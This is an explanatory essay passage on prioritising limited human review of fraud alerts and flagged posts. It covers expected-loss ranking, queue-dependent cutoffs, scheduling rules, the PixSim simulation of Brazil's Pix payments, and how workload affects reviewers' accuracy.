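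Automatic blocking also changes the comparison between X and Y. If wrongly blocking X costs $20, blocking it has an expected loss of $2, so a review of X is worth $2 rather than $45. Suppose Y is the payment for a house, and wrongly refusing it costs $2,000. Blocking Y would then have an expected loss of $1,900, so letting it through is still the better automatic decision and a review is still worth $500. Reviewing Y now prevents more expected loss per minute as well as per review. If the law or company policy requires a person to approve every refusal, however, automatic blocking is unavailable and a review of X is still worth $45.

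Lykouris and Weng use the same measure for posts, the smaller of the expected losses from keeping and removing a post. The measure explains why platforms often send only posts with middling scores to reviewers. If the system is equally uncertain about every post, reviewers are most likely to overturn its decision on a borderline one. But uncertainty varies between posts. Suppose that half the posts of one type do 1 unit of harm and the other half do 1.2 units of good. The average is close to the borderline, and keeping such a post has an expected loss of 0.5. One in ten posts of a second type does 20 units of harm, and the rest do 5 units of good. The second type is clearly good on average, but keeping one of its posts has an expected loss of 2, so reviewing it is worth four times as much as reviewing a post of the first type.

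A review also produces a label, which can improve later automatic decisions. When the system has too little data to decide whether to keep a type of post, Lykouris and Weng send some posts of that type to review mainly for their labels. They allow only one such post in the queue at a time, so that collecting labels does not use up the reviewers' capacity.

Marketers face a similar problem when they decide who should get a discount, since a discount is wasted on a customer who would have bought anyway. *Metalearners for Ranking Treatment Effects* (Vanderschueren, Verbeke and colleagues, 2024) ranks customers by the extra profit a promotion would bring.

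### Training a model on costs and capacity

A team can multiply a model's probabilities by the amounts at stake, but the training that produced those probabilities usually ignored both the amounts and the review budget. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017) describes this as the standard practice and proposes training models for the decision instead. One way to do so is cost-sensitive learning, which penalises a model's errors by what they cost. For fraud, Vanderschueren and colleagues charge a fixed $c_f = 10$ for an investigation and the full amount $A$ for a missed fraud. If a model gives a payment a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and $y$ is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, the training penalty is

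$$s\,c_f + y(1-s)A$$

Their own method also accounts for review capacity during training, using the probability $w_i$ that reviewers reach place $i$ on the list. If $r_i$ is the profit from reviewing the alert in place $i$, the list's expected profit is $\sum_i w_i r_i$. This sum is very similar to discounted cumulative gain, a measure of search-result quality whose weights also decrease down the list. The researchers replaced the usual weights with $w_i$ and trained with LambdaMART, a search-ranking method that builds decision trees by comparing pairs of items. Putting two alerts in the wrong order reduces expected profit by $(w_i - w_j)(r_i - r_j)$, so the training concentrates on mistakes that reviewers are likely to encounter.

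They assumed that review capacity follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 100 reviews and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. Reviewers then have a 99% chance of reaching place 10, a 50% chance of reaching place 100 and a 5% chance of reaching place 500. Ranking mistakes between places 1,000 and 2,000 hardly count because reviewers are unlikely to get that far.

Of the 14 datasets, seven concerned credit scoring, three fraud, two marketing and two customer retention. All four models used the same kind of decision tree.

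| Model | Expected profit | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | 0.212 | 0.50 |
| Cost-sensitive classification | 0.294 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary ranking | 0.247 | 0.66 |
| Cost-sensitive ranking | 0.359 | 0.61 |

The profits are averages over the datasets and appear to be fractions of what a perfect ranking would have earned. Adding only costs to the ordinary classifier raised profit by 0.08, adding only capacity raised it by 0.04, and adding both raised it by 0.15.

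The researchers tested significance by comparing how the models ranked on each dataset. They report that the profit difference between the two models trained without costs, 0.247 against 0.212, was not significant. Cost-sensitive ranking also came first on a measure of profit over the whole list, but its leads over the two classifiers were not significant. They do not say the same of its lead in expected profit. The test is demanding because, with four models and 14 datasets, the best model must be about 1.2 ranks ahead of another on average for the difference to be significant.

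The 2022 preprint gives standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.19 for the profits. The 2024 journal version gives 0.05 for the same averages and also labels these figures as standard deviations. They match the preprint's figures divided by the square root of 14, so they are probably standard errors. Anyone who took the label literally would think the results varied much less between datasets than they did.

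A more serious problem is that the experiment omits the most obvious comparison, which is to rank cases by the ordinary classifier's probability multiplied by the amount at stake. It ranked cases only by each classifier's output. This simpler method may therefore achieve some of the profit gained from cost-sensitive training.

### Later evidence

No other team seems to have repeated the experiment, but later studies test parts of it. Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, prove that ranking cases by their true probability of harm is the best way to find as many harmful cases as possible, whatever the review capacity. Training a model for a specific capacity can therefore help only because real models make errors, which the training can move to parts of the list that nobody reviews.

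Fraiman and Fraiman then tested the idea on Taiwanese credit-card defaults, using data that Vanderschueren and colleagues had also used. They varied the share of defaulters from 0.5% to 5%. A model tuned to find defaulters within the available capacity found more of them than the same model tuned for accuracy, and the gain was largest when defaults were rarest. This supports training models for the available capacity, although the researchers counted defaulters rather than money.

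Li and Ma (2025), in *Learn to Rank Risky Investors*, got a less favourable result for LambdaMART on a card-payment dataset. The financial loss was about 58,000 for an ordinary classifier, 73,000 for LambdaMART and 84,000 for a version of LambdaMART weighted by profit. Their own neural-network ranking model had the lowest loss, at 31,000. But they had replaced the fraud labels with a label for the largest 1% of payments, so the models were learning to recognise large payments, and the results are only weak evidence of how well or badly each model would rank fraud.

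Li (2026), in *When Does Machine Learning Beat Value Sorting?*, makes the missing comparison, but for late deliveries. The loss from a shipment is its value times the number of days it is late, and a manager can check 10% of shipments. Li trained on earlier shipments and tested on later ones, using data from a procurement programme (SCMS), a logistics dataset (DataCo) and a Brazilian online marketplace (Olist). The table shows the percentage of the total loss that came from the checked shipments.

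| Ranking | SCMS | DataCo | Olist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the shipment | 54.7 | 22.2 | 46.4 |
| Probability of delay | 23.7 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| Probability × value | 54.6 | 28.7 | 43.0 |
| Predicted days late × value | 49.3 | 32.3 | 41.5 |
| The same, after cost-sensitive retraining | 45.9 | 32.3 | 38.5 |

Ranking by probability alone did badly on all three datasets. Ranking by predicted delay multiplied by value did much better, but it beat a plain sort by value only on DataCo. It was clearly worse than the plain sort on Olist, and on SCMS the difference could be due to chance. The model explained 27% of the variation in delays on DataCo and essentially none on the other two datasets, where multiplying by its predictions mostly added noise to the already good sort by value.

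In Li's tests, cost-sensitive retraining never improved on multiplication. This is compatible with the gains that Vanderschueren and colleagues found, because they compared cost-sensitive training with a model that ignored costs. Li tested only one kind of retraining, which gives valuable shipments more weight.

Li recommends keeping the plain sort by value as a permanent benchmark, including in fraud screening, and acknowledges that it is strong partly because value is one of the two factors in the loss. It should do worse for fraud, where the probability can differ a thousandfold between payments. A fraudster who knew about the sort could also avoid review by stealing small amounts. But the comparison takes almost no effort, and if a team's model can't beat the plain sort, its probabilities are not helping.

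### When the probabilities are wrong

If a team ranks alerts by probability alone, correcting the scores without changing their order leaves the list the same, so calibration does not matter until the team multiplies the probabilities by amounts. Alert Y ranks above X on expected loss only if Y's probability is more than 0.45%. If the model gives Y 5% and the true probability is 0.4%, the team wrongly ranks Y above X, although an error of less than five percentage points would look minor in most accuracy tests.

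Ranking by expected loss tends to move payments with overestimated fraud probabilities toward the top of the list. Suppose that 1,000 payments of $10,000 each have a true fraud probability of 0.1%, and the model wrongly gives 50 of them a probability of 5%. Reviewing each of those 50 appears to prevent an expected loss of $500, so they go near the top, but the true figure is $10. For larger payments, a smaller error in the probability is enough to waste a review.

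A model can be right on average and still exaggerate the risk of large payments, which is a reason to check calibration separately for large and small amounts. The team can add up the expected losses of the alerts it reviewed last month and compare the total with the losses reviewers found. If reviewers found only a third of the predicted loss among payments over $5,000, the team should lower those probabilities before ranking the next batch. The comparison covers only reviewed alerts, so it cannot reveal large payments whose risk the model underestimates.

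### Losses that an average hides

Even with correct probabilities, a team might not want to maximise expected value. Suppose that 20 alerts a day each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a $20 million loss that would bankrupt the company. Reviewing one prevents an expected loss of $200, so a team that fills its capacity with reviews that each prevent at least $300 never opens them. Over 250 working days it skips 5,000 such alerts, which gives the company about a 4.9% chance of bankruptcy each year.

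The company can respond with a limit on tail loss, which caps the probability or size of its worst outcomes. To keep the yearly chance of bankruptcy below 1%, it can skip about 1,000 of these alerts a year, or four a day, and must review the other 16. If those reviews displace alerts worth $300 each, the limit costs $1,600 a day in expected value, or $400,000 a year. The company can then decide whether the extra safety is worth that price.

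The calculation assumes that the alerts are independent and the probability is right. The limit is too loose if one flaw could cause several losses at once, or if the true probability is higher than assumed. At one in 20,000, skipping all 5,000 alerts would carry a 22% risk of bankruptcy, and few teams have enough history to tell that probability from the assumed one. The size of the loss can be just as hard to estimate. Li warns that multiplying delay by value may fail when a late delivery stops a production line or breaches a contract, because the damage then jumps at a threshold.

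A mandatory review class avoids the need for a precise probability. Items in the class may not proceed without review, however long the queue is, and the team ranks everything else for the remaining capacity. This also suits harms with no agreed dollar value, such as a threat of violence in a post. But if ten mandatory reviews a day displace ten alerts worth $120 each, a team that keeps the rule accepts losing $1,200 of expected value a day. Like a small fixed cutoff, the class also creates a workload that depends on how many items arrive, and if it is defined too broadly, it can take up the whole review capacity.

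Expected-loss ranking can also leave the same people unprotected every day. If the last review each day is expected to prevent a $100 loss, the team will never review a $40 theft, even one that is certain. Alerts for customers who make only small payments then never get reviewed, although $40 may matter more to them than $10,000 does to a large company.

Part of this problem comes from counting losses one payment at a time. If a merchant has taken $40 from each of 200 customers, one review of the merchant could stop an $8,000 fraud, and ranking merchants instead of payments would put that merchant near the top. For isolated thefts, the bank can give extra weight to losses that are large relative to the customer's balance, or reserve some reviews for small claims. It can also refund small claims automatically, which protects the customer without using a reviewer but leaves the thief free to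 continue.

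## Raising the cutoff as the queue grows

Every alert that joins a review queue can delay the alerts behind it, and the delay is worse when the queue is long, because a long queue takes longer to clear. Suppose one reviewer takes alerts in order of arrival and each review takes six minutes. If nothing else is waiting and the next alert comes ten minutes later, admitting an alert delays no other. But if the reviewer has a backlog and another 40 alerts will arrive before it clears, admitting one more delays each of those 40 by six minutes, or four hours in total. If an hour's delay costs $5 per alert, the admission costs $20 on the busy day and nothing on the quiet one, so a review worth $10 is worthwhile only on the quiet day. (The dollar examples in this section are invented.)

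A queue-dependent cutoff accounts for this cost by rising as more alerts wait and falling as the queue clears. The right cutoff depends on the number of alerts waiting because alerts can wait and reviewers keep working. If reviewers had to take or pass each alert immediately, it would depend instead on how many reviews were left in the day.

### Charging each post for congestion

Lykouris and Weng derive a cutoff of this kind for content moderation. In their model, time passes in short periods, and the platform knows only a new post's type, which represents the information a classifier provides about it. The platform immediately decides whether to keep or remove the post, and separately decides whether to send it to the review queue. The automatic decision to keep or remove the post stands until a reviewer corrects it.

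Let $r_k$ be the average loss per period from the better of the two automatic decisions on a post of type $k$. The post would attract views for $\ell_k$ periods, so the expected loss is $r_k\ell_k$ if nobody reviews it. If a reviewer finishes with it after $d$ periods, the expected loss is at most $r_k d$. Sending more posts to review therefore reduces the loss from unreviewed posts but increases the loss from delay.

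The platform can measure the total delay by counting the queue. Three posts that wait through one period add three periods of delay between them, so the total delay equals the queue length added up over all periods. (Queueing theorists call this Little's law.) If $Q_k(t)$ posts of type $k$ are already waiting when another one arrives, the platform admits the new post only if

$$\beta\, r_k \ell_k \;\ge\; Q_k(t)$$

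The left side is the loss from leaving the post unreviewed, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, and the right side is the congestion charge. Lykouris and Weng set $\beta = 1/\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$, where $K$ is the number of types and $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest lifetime, and call the rule BACID.

Suppose there are four types and the longest lifetime is 100 periods, so that $\beta$ is 1/20.

| Type | Loss per period | Lifetime | Loss without review | Admit if no more than this many are waiting |
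|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| B | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 2 |
| C | 1.0 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| D | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

Each waiting post raises the cutoff for its own type by 20. When three B posts are waiting, the cutoff for type B is 60, so another B post, with an expected loss of 40, does not get in. Since all B posts have the same expected loss, the rule limits the B queue to three posts. Types with a higher expected loss can have longer queues.

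Reviewers then choose the type with the largest $\mu_k Q_k(t)$, where $\mu_k$ is the rate at which a reviewer completes posts of that type, and take its oldest post. If six A posts and three B posts are waiting, with completion rates of 0.3 and 0.8, the products are 1.8 and 2.4, so reviewers take a B post first. Harm affects this order indirectly, through the queue limits. When every queue is near its limit, types are ranked roughly by $\mu_k r_k\ell_k$, the loss prevented per period of a reviewer's time.

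The proof uses the queue length to estimate $\lambda$, the value of one more review. The estimate at time $t$ is $Q_k(t)/\beta$, which requires no forecast of arrivals or staffing, unlike the cutoffs that Dervovic and colleagues calculated from past days.

### How much the rule can lose

Lykouris and Weng use a small example to show why fixed rules fail. One post arrives every period, and reviewers can complete one every two periods on average. Each unreviewed post loses the platform 100 over its lifetime. All the posts are of the same type, so a fixed cutoff must send either all of them to review or none. If it sends none, the platform loses 100 per period. If it sends all of them, the queue grows by about one post every two periods until each post waits longer than its lifetime, and the loss climbs back towards 100. Lykouris and Weng prove that the average loss in this case is at least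 about 67 per period. If the platform could review half the posts without delay, it would lose 50.

A platform could avoid both extremes by admitting a random half of the posts. Lykouris and Weng test such a rule in their simulations, but their theoretical comparison is with the two extremes.

A rule's regret is its extra loss per period compared with a benchmark that knows the arrival rates and capacity and reviews its chosen posts without delay. Regret can grow in proportion to the posts' lifetime under the two extreme rules, but at most with the square root of the lifetime under BACID. If posts stay in circulation four times as long, the loss at stake quadruples, but the guaranteed limit on BACID's regret doubles.

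The square root comes from the choice of $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ admits more posts, so the platform loses less from unreviewed posts and more from delay. In the simplest case, where losses are at most 1 per period, the excess from unreviewed posts is at most $1/\beta$ and the loss from delay is at most about $K\beta\ell_{\max}$. These bounds are equal when $\beta = 1/\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$. In the four-type example, both bounds are then 20. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic rule in a broad class can guarantee slower growth with the lifetime.

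The guarantee weakens as the number of types increases, because the charge for a new post counts only waiting posts of the same type. If a thousand types each had one post waiting, the queue would be long but the charge would still be small. An extended version of the rule therefore groups types that take about equally long to review and bases the charge on all the posts waiting in the new post's group.

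The simulation runs for 500,000 periods with two types of post. One is usually harmless and the other is borderline, so reviewing a borderline post is worth about four times as much. In every 5,000 periods, nine reviewers work for the first 4,000 and two for the rest, which is enough to review about 63% of the posts. BACID's regret stayed close to zero at every lifetime tested, from 50 to 500 periods, while the regret of the five rival rules generally rose in proportion to the lifetime. One rival was given the arrival rates and staffing and randomly admitted the ideal share of each type. It still did much worse than BACID because it did not adjust when the queue happened to be long.

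The simulated posts follow the theory's assumptions, so the result shows little about how the rule would perform on a real platform. The model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, that the platform knows each post's lifetime in advance, and that a post does the same harm in every period.

### Which alert to review next

The admission rule determines how long the queue gets, but the order in which reviewers take alerts also affects how much harm waiting does. If the harm from leaving an alert waiting grows by a constant amount per hour, a long-established rule is to rank alerts by that amount multiplied by the service rate, which is the number of such alerts a reviewer could complete in an hour. Queueing theorists call this the $c\mu$ rule, where $c$ is the hourly harm and $\mu$ is the service rate.

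Suppose alert X costs $6 for each hour until its review is finished and takes 10 minutes to review, while alert Y costs $10 per hour and takes 30 minutes. Their scores are $6 \times 6 = 36$ and $10 \times 2 = 20$, so X goes first. X is finished after 10 minutes and Y after 40, for a total cost of $7.67. In the opposite order, the total is $9. Y costs more per hour of delay, but reviewing it first delays X by 30 minutes.

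The $c\mu$ rule resembles ranking by value per minute, but it assumes that every alert eventually gets a review, whereas a team with fixed review capacity must decide which alerts never get one. The generalised form of the rule allows the cost per hour to rise with waiting time, so an alert can move up the order as it ages.

Reviewers usually know only an alert's predicted class when they choose it. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) shows that using the cost of the predicted class can put the queue in the wrong order. Suppose that a threat costs $20 for each hour it stays up and an insult costs $2. Of the posts a model labels as threats, 30% are threats, compared with 10% of those it labels as insults, and the rest of both groups are insults. An hour's delay then costs $7.40 on average for a post labelled as a threat and $3.80 for one labelled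 as an insult. If posts labelled as threats take three times as long to review, reviewers should start with those labelled as insults, but they would start with the supposed threats if they assumed every label was correct.

The corrected rule of Lee and colleagues uses these averages, calculated from how often the model has confused one class with another. They prove that the rule minimises the total penalty for delay as the reviewers' workload approaches capacity, provided that each further hour of waiting adds a larger penalty than the last. In a simulated moderation queue of real online comments in ten classes, the rule had a lower penalty than the best of 672 versions of a reinforcement-learning system, which learned its review order by trial and error.

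The rule depends on a stable arrival rate and accurate estimates of error rates. Lee and colleagues warn that a trending news story or a coordinated flood of toxic posts would make the arrival rate unstable, and that error rates estimated only from reviewed posts may be biased. The rule may therefore be least reliable during a surge, when the order of review matters most.

### Posts whose harm is still uncertain

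Even with perfect labels, nobody knows how many people will see a post tomorrow. Makhijani and colleagues objected in 2021 that the cost of delay on Facebook depends on views, which need not grow in the smooth way the $c\mu$ literature assumes. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues address this case in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025).

In their example, one text post and one video arrive every period, and reviewers have time to check only one item. A text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. A video does 3 units in its first period, then has an even chance of either doing no more harm or going viral and doing 6 units in each of the next four periods. A new video has higher immediate harm than a text post (3 units against 2) and higher expected total harm (15 against 10). Under either ranking, reviewers always take the new video, so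 every text post goes unreviewed, which results in 10 units of harm per period.

The platform does better if reviewers wait a period to see which videos go viral, then review a viral video when there is one and the newest text post otherwise. Each video then does 3 units of harm before anyone acts, and half the text posts do their full 10 units, so the average loss is 8 units per period.

To find such orders in general, Gocmen and colleagues put a price $\gamma$ on a review and rank each post by

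$$\text{index now} = \text{harm this period} + E\big[\min(\gamma,\ \text{index next period})\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is again the value of one more review, which the researchers calculate from the arrival rate, the capacity and the way posts usually develop. The minimum limits the future harm to $\gamma$ because reviewers can still use a review to deal with the post later. In the example $\gamma$ is 10, since one more review would let reviewers deal with one more text post. A viral video then has an index of 16, a new text post 10 and a new video $3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(10) = 8$, which gives the better order.

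The researchers prove that in a large system with more posts than reviewers can handle, the rule's average cost approaches the lowest possible. They also tested a simpler version that platforms could build from existing models for predicting views. It multiplies the probability that a post breaks the rules by the sum of its recent views and a capped forecast of its remaining views. On real view histories of YouTube videos with invented violation probabilities, this version let through at least 3.6% fewer violating views than each of three rankings that platforms use now. With it, reviewers could match those rankings' results in 11% to 20% fewer hours. The researchers counted violating views using the same kind of probability that the ranking used, not human verdicts on each video, so real savings may differ.

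### Instant payments that settle by default

None of these models includes a hard deadline after which an unreviewed item goes through. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a deadline for Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, which handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month. Completed transfers are final, but a bank may hold a suspicious one for up to 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. In the simulation, the transfer settles automatically if its alert isn't reviewed in time.

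The simulation covers about 1.08 million accounts at the reported rate of fraud. In the baseline, six analysts work shifts that match the daily pattern of arrivals and take alerts in order. A typical review takes six minutes. Analysts stop between 50% and 85% of the frauds they review, depending on the type, and wrongly refuse 3% of genuine payments. Zeimarani and colleagues compare several rules on the same simulated payments:

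- No intervention lets every payment through.
- The hourly cap sends payments above a fixed cutoff to review, up to a maximum number per hour.
- The fixed rule sends payments above a fixed cutoff to review and automatically blocks those above a second, higher cutoff.
- The queue-dependent rule raises its review cutoff as the queue grows and never blocks automatically.

The table shows the share of the victims' money that was lost and the share that the rule stopped before it left their accounts. Some of the rest was recovered or stopped later.

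| Rule | Lost, six analysts | Stopped, six analysts | Lost, three analysts | Stopped, three analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.785 | 0 | 0.785 | 0 |
| Hourly cap | 0.408 | 0.324 | 0.527 | 0.222 |
| Queue-dependent | 0.221 | 0.516 | 0.314 | 0.402 |
| Fixed, with automatic blocking | 0.121 | 0.565 | 0.320 | 0.244 |

With six analysts, the fixed rule lost much less than the queue-dependent rule (95% interval for the difference: 0.091 to 0.110). But automatic blocking probably explains much of this advantage. The fixed rule blocks the most suspicious payments outright, while the queue-dependent rule sends them to analysts, who let through 45% of the frauds of the most common type. Automatic blocking also refused few genuine payments in this test, only 43 of the roughly 404 refused under the fixed rule in 20 days. Analysts refused the rest by mistake. The comparison therefore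 doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff. Zeimarani and colleagues did not test both rules with the same automatic block, which would have been fairer.

The hourly cap is not a good test of a fixed review budget either. As described, it limits the number of alerts without ranking them. It also seems to have used less of the team's time than the fixed rule. Analysts wrongly refuse 3% of the genuine payments they review, so the number of wrong refusals implies that they reviewed about 8,000 genuine payments under the hourly cap, compared with 12,000 under the fixed rule. Top-k ranking with the full capacity might have done much better.

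### What changes with a smaller team

With three analysts, the fixed rule loses its advantage. The difference in lost money is 0.006, with an interval from −0.019 to 0.030, so the simulation does not show which rule is better. Halving the team improved the queue-dependent rule's performance relative to the fixed rule in all 20 simulated worlds.

With three analysts, 77% of alerts expired under the fixed rule, compared with 12% under the queue-dependent rule. The researchers set the cutoff to keep five analysts busy, so three could review about 60% of the alerts, and the shortage of analysts alone would make only about 40% expire. The rest probably expired because analysts reviewed alerts in order of arrival. In an overloaded queue, an alert reaches an analyst shortly before its deadline, and a review that takes several minutes often finishes too late. Raising the cutoff keeps the queue short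 enough for analysts to finish in time.

The two rules differ more clearly in the payments they stop before the money leaves the account, with 0.402 for the queue-dependent rule and 0.244 for the fixed one. The fixed rule makes up the difference by catching later transfers, because every bank in the simulation uses the same rule and so also screens the transfers that criminals make as they move the stolen money between accounts. A bank adopting a rule on its own could not count on other banks to do this. For such a bank, the queue-dependent rule looks better when analysts are scarce, although the simulated criminal accounts may be easier to recognise than real ones.

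The measure of loss also omits delays to genuine customers whose payments expire in the queue. The bank holds these payments for half an hour, then lets them through without review. Zeimarani and colleagues count wrongly refused payments but not these delays, which favours the rule with more expired alerts.

They also looked for the team size at which the queue-dependent rule starts to outperform the fixed rule. In the first ten simulated worlds, the fixed rule lost less with five analysts, but with four it lost 0.046 more than the queue-dependent rule, with an interval from 0.031 to 0.062. Because they had noticed this apparent reversal while examining several team sizes, they ran ten more worlds with four analysts, deciding beforehand to count the reversal only if the new interval lay entirely above zero. The new difference was 0.017, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.051, so the test did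 not confirm the reversal. Combining all 20 worlds gives an interval above zero, but that includes the ten worlds that had suggested the reversal. The results support the claim that a smaller team reduces the fixed rule's advantage, but they don't identify a team size at which a bank should switch rules.

All of these figures depend on assumptions about the simulated analysts' speed and accuracy, because Zeimarani and colleagues found no public data on either. The queue would be longer if analysts were slower, and automatic blocking would look worse if they caught more fraud. The share of stolen money recovered in the simulation (9.6%) is close to the share Pix recovered in 2025 (9.0%), but this comparison does not test the analyst queue.

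### Moving the shifts instead

A team can also reduce the number of alerts that expire by changing when its analysts work. Suppose 60 alerts arrive each hour during a 12-hour day shift and 20 each hour during a 12-hour night shift. A team that can review 45 an hour around the clock has enough capacity for all 960 alerts, with 120 reviews to spare. But it falls short by 15 an hour during the day, and if alerts expire within 30 minutes, the night shift cannot catch up. About 180 alerts expire, while the night shift could review 300 more than it receives. If the team moves half of its night capacity to the day, it can review an average of 67.5 alerts an hour by day and 22.5 at night, which covers the average load in both shifts.

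PixSim shows the same effect. When Zeimarani and colleagues spread the six-analyst team's hours evenly over the day, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired. Matching the shifts to arrivals, with the same total hours, cut that to 2% and reduced the share of money lost from 27.1% to 12.1%.

With evenly spread shifts, the queue-dependent rule lost 0.267, so switching to it would hardly have helped. This team needed a new schedule more than a new cutoff, and the schedule required neither extra hours nor a better model. But managers can only schedule for patterns they can predict. If a batch of stolen card numbers arrives on a quiet night, a team still needs a rule for choosing which alerts to skip.

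Scheduling matters less when alerts have longer deadlines. If the alerts in the example could wait until morning, the night shift could work through the day's backlog. Spreading review hours evenly would then delay some alerts, but none would expire.

### When scores bunch at the ceiling

Raising a cutoff works only if it removes some alerts. The queue-dependent rule in PixSim applies its cutoff to the estimated probability of fraud and never raises it above 0.999. If thousands of payments score higher than that, which is called score saturation, the rule sends all of them to review however long the queue is.

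Zeimarani and colleagues tested it by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the model's scores, which made the ranking worse and pushed many scores to the extremes. They also tested a rank-based version of the queue-dependent rule. Instead of comparing each probability with a cutoff, it reviews a share $s$ of the highest scores from the current and previous hour, with

$$s = \frac{s_0}{1 + 0.25\,Q/N}$$

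where $s_0$ is a starting share, $Q$ the number of alerts waiting and $N$ the number of analysts. When four alerts are waiting per analyst, the share is half what it would be with an empty queue.

The table shows the share of money lost as the scores get worse, averaged over three runs. With no intervention, the share lost is 0.782.

| ROC-AUC of the scores | Hourly cap | Fixed, with blocking | Queue-dependent, by probability | Queue-dependent, by rank |
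|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.941 (no added noise) | 0.404 | 0.122 | 0.212 | 0.223 |
| 0.902 | 0.487 | 0.198 | 0.332 | 0.340 |
| 0.874 | 0.546 | 0.312 | 0.746 | 0.407 |
| 0.818 | 0.675 | 0.574 | 0.759 | 0.615 |
| 0.698 | 0.692 | 0.549 | 0.742 | 0.760 |

The probability-based rule fails between the second and third rows. At a ROC-AUC of 0.874, 99% of its alerts expire and it does little better than no intervention. The rank-based rule works at higher noise levels because it selects a share of the payments and doesn't depend on the probabilities. It fails at the highest noise level, where 87% of its alerts expire, probably because too many payments share the top score for ranking to separate them.

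With good scores, the rank-based rule is slightly worse in the baseline (0.233 against 0.221, averaged over 20 runs) and clearly worse with three analysts (0.399 against 0.314). It sends a similar share of payments to review whether an hour has many frauds or none, while the probability-based rule sends more when more payments look dangerous. A bank therefore has to weigh the probability-based rule's better performance in normal conditions against the rank-based rule's smaller risk of collapse.

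Failure is more expensive with automatic blocking. The fixed rule in the last row blocks about 423,000 genuine payments, although it appears to lose the least. With an assumed harm of R$50 plus 2% of the amount for each of these payments, its total cost is 7.8 times the value of the fraud it is meant to prevent. No intervention costs 0.782 times that value, and the cheapest rule, which is probability-based, costs 0.747 times, so none of the rules gains the bank much with scores this poor.

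A team that monitors only ROC-AUC could miss such problems. When the researchers removed data about the receiving account from the model's inputs, the model's ROC-AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.992, but the share of the fixed rule's alerts that were payments by victims fell from 6.3% to 2.8%. A team can check more directly by counting the payments that score above the highest cutoff the rule can set and comparing the count with its review capacity.

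Saturation can also occur when the scores are good. In a test with five times as much fraud and the same six analysts, the model ranked victims' payments very well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.991. But the probability-based rule reached its ceiling again, and 56% of its alerts expired. So a ceiling that is harmless on ordinary days can disable the rule in a surge. Zeimarani and colleagues conclude that a bank using the rule would have to remove the ceiling. If many payments have the same score, the bank would also need another way to order them, such as by amount.

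## How workload changes reviewers' accuracy

A team can raise its nominal review capacity by asking reviewers to handle more alerts per shift. But overloaded teams lose some alerts to expiry, as PixSim showed, and they may also be less accurate on the alerts they do review.

Suppose that reviewers who handle $k$ alerts in a shift stop a share $q(k)$ of the harm in them. Let $e_i$ be the expected loss from alert $i$ if nobody reviews it, and $E(k)$ the total for the first $k$ alerts. Ignoring delays and wrong refusals, the team prevents a loss of $q(k)E(k)$, and one more review changes this by

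$$q(k+1)\,e_{k+1} - \big[q(k) - q(k+1)\big]E(k)$$

Reviewing an extra alert in the same shift prevents some loss, but it slightly lowers the team's accuracy on every other alert. In an invented example, a team reviews 100 alerts with a total expected loss of $30,000 and prevents 80% of it. The team then adds ten alerts to the same shift, each with an expected loss of $100. If accuracy stayed at 80%, the team would prevent another $800. If accuracy falls to 78% across all 110 alerts, the team prevents only $180 more than before, and if it falls to 77%, the team prevents $130 less.

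The value of the best unreviewed alert therefore overstates what a team gains by making its reviewers work faster. It is a better estimate of what the team gains by hiring another reviewer, because a new reviewer does not add to anyone else's workload.

Accuracy can fall for several reasons, which need different remedies. Under time pressure, reviewers have fewer minutes for each alert, so the team needs more staff or fewer alerts. Fatigue lowers accuracy over a long shift even when reviewers have enough time for each decision, and breaks can help. Habituation occurs when reviewers have seen so many false alarms that they expect the next alert to be false too, so the team needs to remove false alarms. Reviewers also differ in skill, so accuracy depends partly on who gets which alert.

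### Less time for each decision

The US Patent Office gives examiners less time per application each time it promotes them to a higher pay grade. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, used this policy to study time pressure by following individual examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion cut the allotted time by roughly 10% to 15%.

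As examiners rose from the lowest grade in the comparison to the highest, their time per application fell by about half, and the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points (15% to 28%). They also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most time to prepare.

Promotion could change an examiner's behaviour for reasons other than the change in allotted time, but the study's design rules out several of them. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners did not receive better applications. Some promotions and pay rises leave the allotted time unchanged, which helps to separate the effect of time from that of status or pay. Frakes and Wasserman also controlled for years of experience, and found that grant rates jumped at the promotions that changed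 the allotted time instead of rising gradually.

A higher grant rate could mean that examiners made more mistakes or that they had been too strict before. After the promotions that reduced examiners' time, inventors who won US patents were less likely to also win them in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. This suggests that many of the additional US patents were weak.

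The errors went mostly in one direction because the law requires examiners to grant an application unless they can give a reason for rejecting it, and granting takes less work than rejecting. Time pressure probably has a similar effect wherever one decision is easier than the other. A rushed fraud analyst who can close an alert with a click but must phone the customer to block a card will tend to miss fraud. If the bank requires a written explanation for every closed alert, the analyst may block too many cards instead.

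The size of the effect may not carry over to alert review. Patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, while many alert reviews take minutes. A fraud team should measure its own error rate at different review speeds before it relies on a figure from patent examination.

### Long sessions and repeated false alarms

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study by Cowley and Gale in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammogram readings, so their misses increased by about half. Cowley and Gale were studying time-of-day effects, so part of the decline may reflect the hour rather than the number of films.

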